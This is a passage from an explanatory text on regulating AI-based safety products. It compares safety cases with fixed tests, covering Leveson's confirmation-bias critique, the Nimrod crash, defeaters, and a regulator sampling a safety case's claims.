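External data may also be less independent than they appear if the developer chose them. Suppose a company tests its classifier at six hospitals, gets sensitivities from 82% to 96%, and reports only the best three. Each reported result is genuine and external, but together they overstate the classifier's sensitivity. The assessor should ask for a list of every dataset the product has been run on, including any the company excluded as unsuitable and the date it excluded them.

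### The criticism of safety cases

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

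The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and said this assumption had reduced the safety case to paperwork.

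Regulators also find safety cases hard to check. SMIRK's safety case needed 34 items even though it covered only a tiny road and a single pedestrian, and a commercial car would need far more. A regulator may have only a few weeks, and fewer specialists than the manufacturer, to review a product that the manufacturer's engineers have worked on for years. Few outsiders can help, because companies worry about liability. SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility, so the team removed most traces of who had done what.

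Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. The first is to use independent assessors, who have no stake in the release. This helps, but Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod for endorsing the case without checking it properly. An assessor whom the manufacturer pays, and can replace, may not question the case hard enough. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the assessor itself and charging the manufacturer.

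Another reply is to write the doubts into the case. For each claim, the writers list the ways it could be false, which some engineers call defeaters, and give the evidence against each one. For example, the claim that reviewers noticed every miss could be false because tired reviewers overlook things. To test this, the manufacturer could hide 200 known misses in the footage and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 150, the true number of misses is probably about a third higher than the recorded number. Unanswered doubts stay in the case, where a regulator can see them. But the writers still choose which doubts to list, and they can't list those they haven't thought of.

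Requiring counter-evidence addresses Leveson's objection more directly. The manufacturer must report the subgroup on which the product performs worst, the tests it failed, and the results from a team assigned to make it fail. This seems the strongest of the replies because it changes what people look for as well as how they write it up. However, little research has tested whether any of these measures makes products safer.

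### Safety cases and fixed tests

A regulator can avoid many of these difficulties by setting fixed tests with a pass mark, as NHTSA does for pedestrian braking.

| | Safety case | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Months of specialist work for the manufacturer, and weeks for the assessor | A few days on a track, once the regulator has designed the tests |
| Comparability | Low, because each manufacturer chooses its own claims and evidence | High, because every product faces the same tests |
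| Ease of gaming | A manufacturer can choose favourable claims, data and assumptions | A manufacturer can tune the product to the tests |

The difference in cost is smaller than it looks in the table, because a competent manufacturer has to do much of the analysis in a safety case anyway. The extra documents could still be a serious burden for a small company.

Fixed tests are much better than safety cases for comparing products. A buyer can learn that one car avoided the dummy at 60 km/h and another hit it. The buyer can't compare the cars this way from their safety cases if one covers people within 50 metres and the other covers people within 80.

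Manufacturers can game both track tests and safety cases, but the gaming is detected in different ways. A car tuned to the standard dummy does very well until testers change the dummy's clothes, as IIHS did. A safety case at least records the choices that favour the manufacturer, so a careful reader with the necessary skill and access can find them. Anyone can check a failed track test from the video, however.

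For braking systems, regulators could sensibly require both fixed tests, as a minimum, and a safety case for the people and conditions that the tests leave out. Fixed tests suit skin-lesion products less well, because a public set of test images would soon lose its value as developers trained on it. A regulator could instead keep the images hidden and run the products on them itself.

Regulators could also reduce the work of checking a safety case by sampling its claims. Suppose a case contains 50 claims, and the regulator picks ten at random, asks for the raw data and repeats the analysis. If ten of the 50 claims are unsound, the regulator has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one is unsound, the chance is 20%, so the regulator should always check the claims whose failure could kill someone and sample only from the rest.
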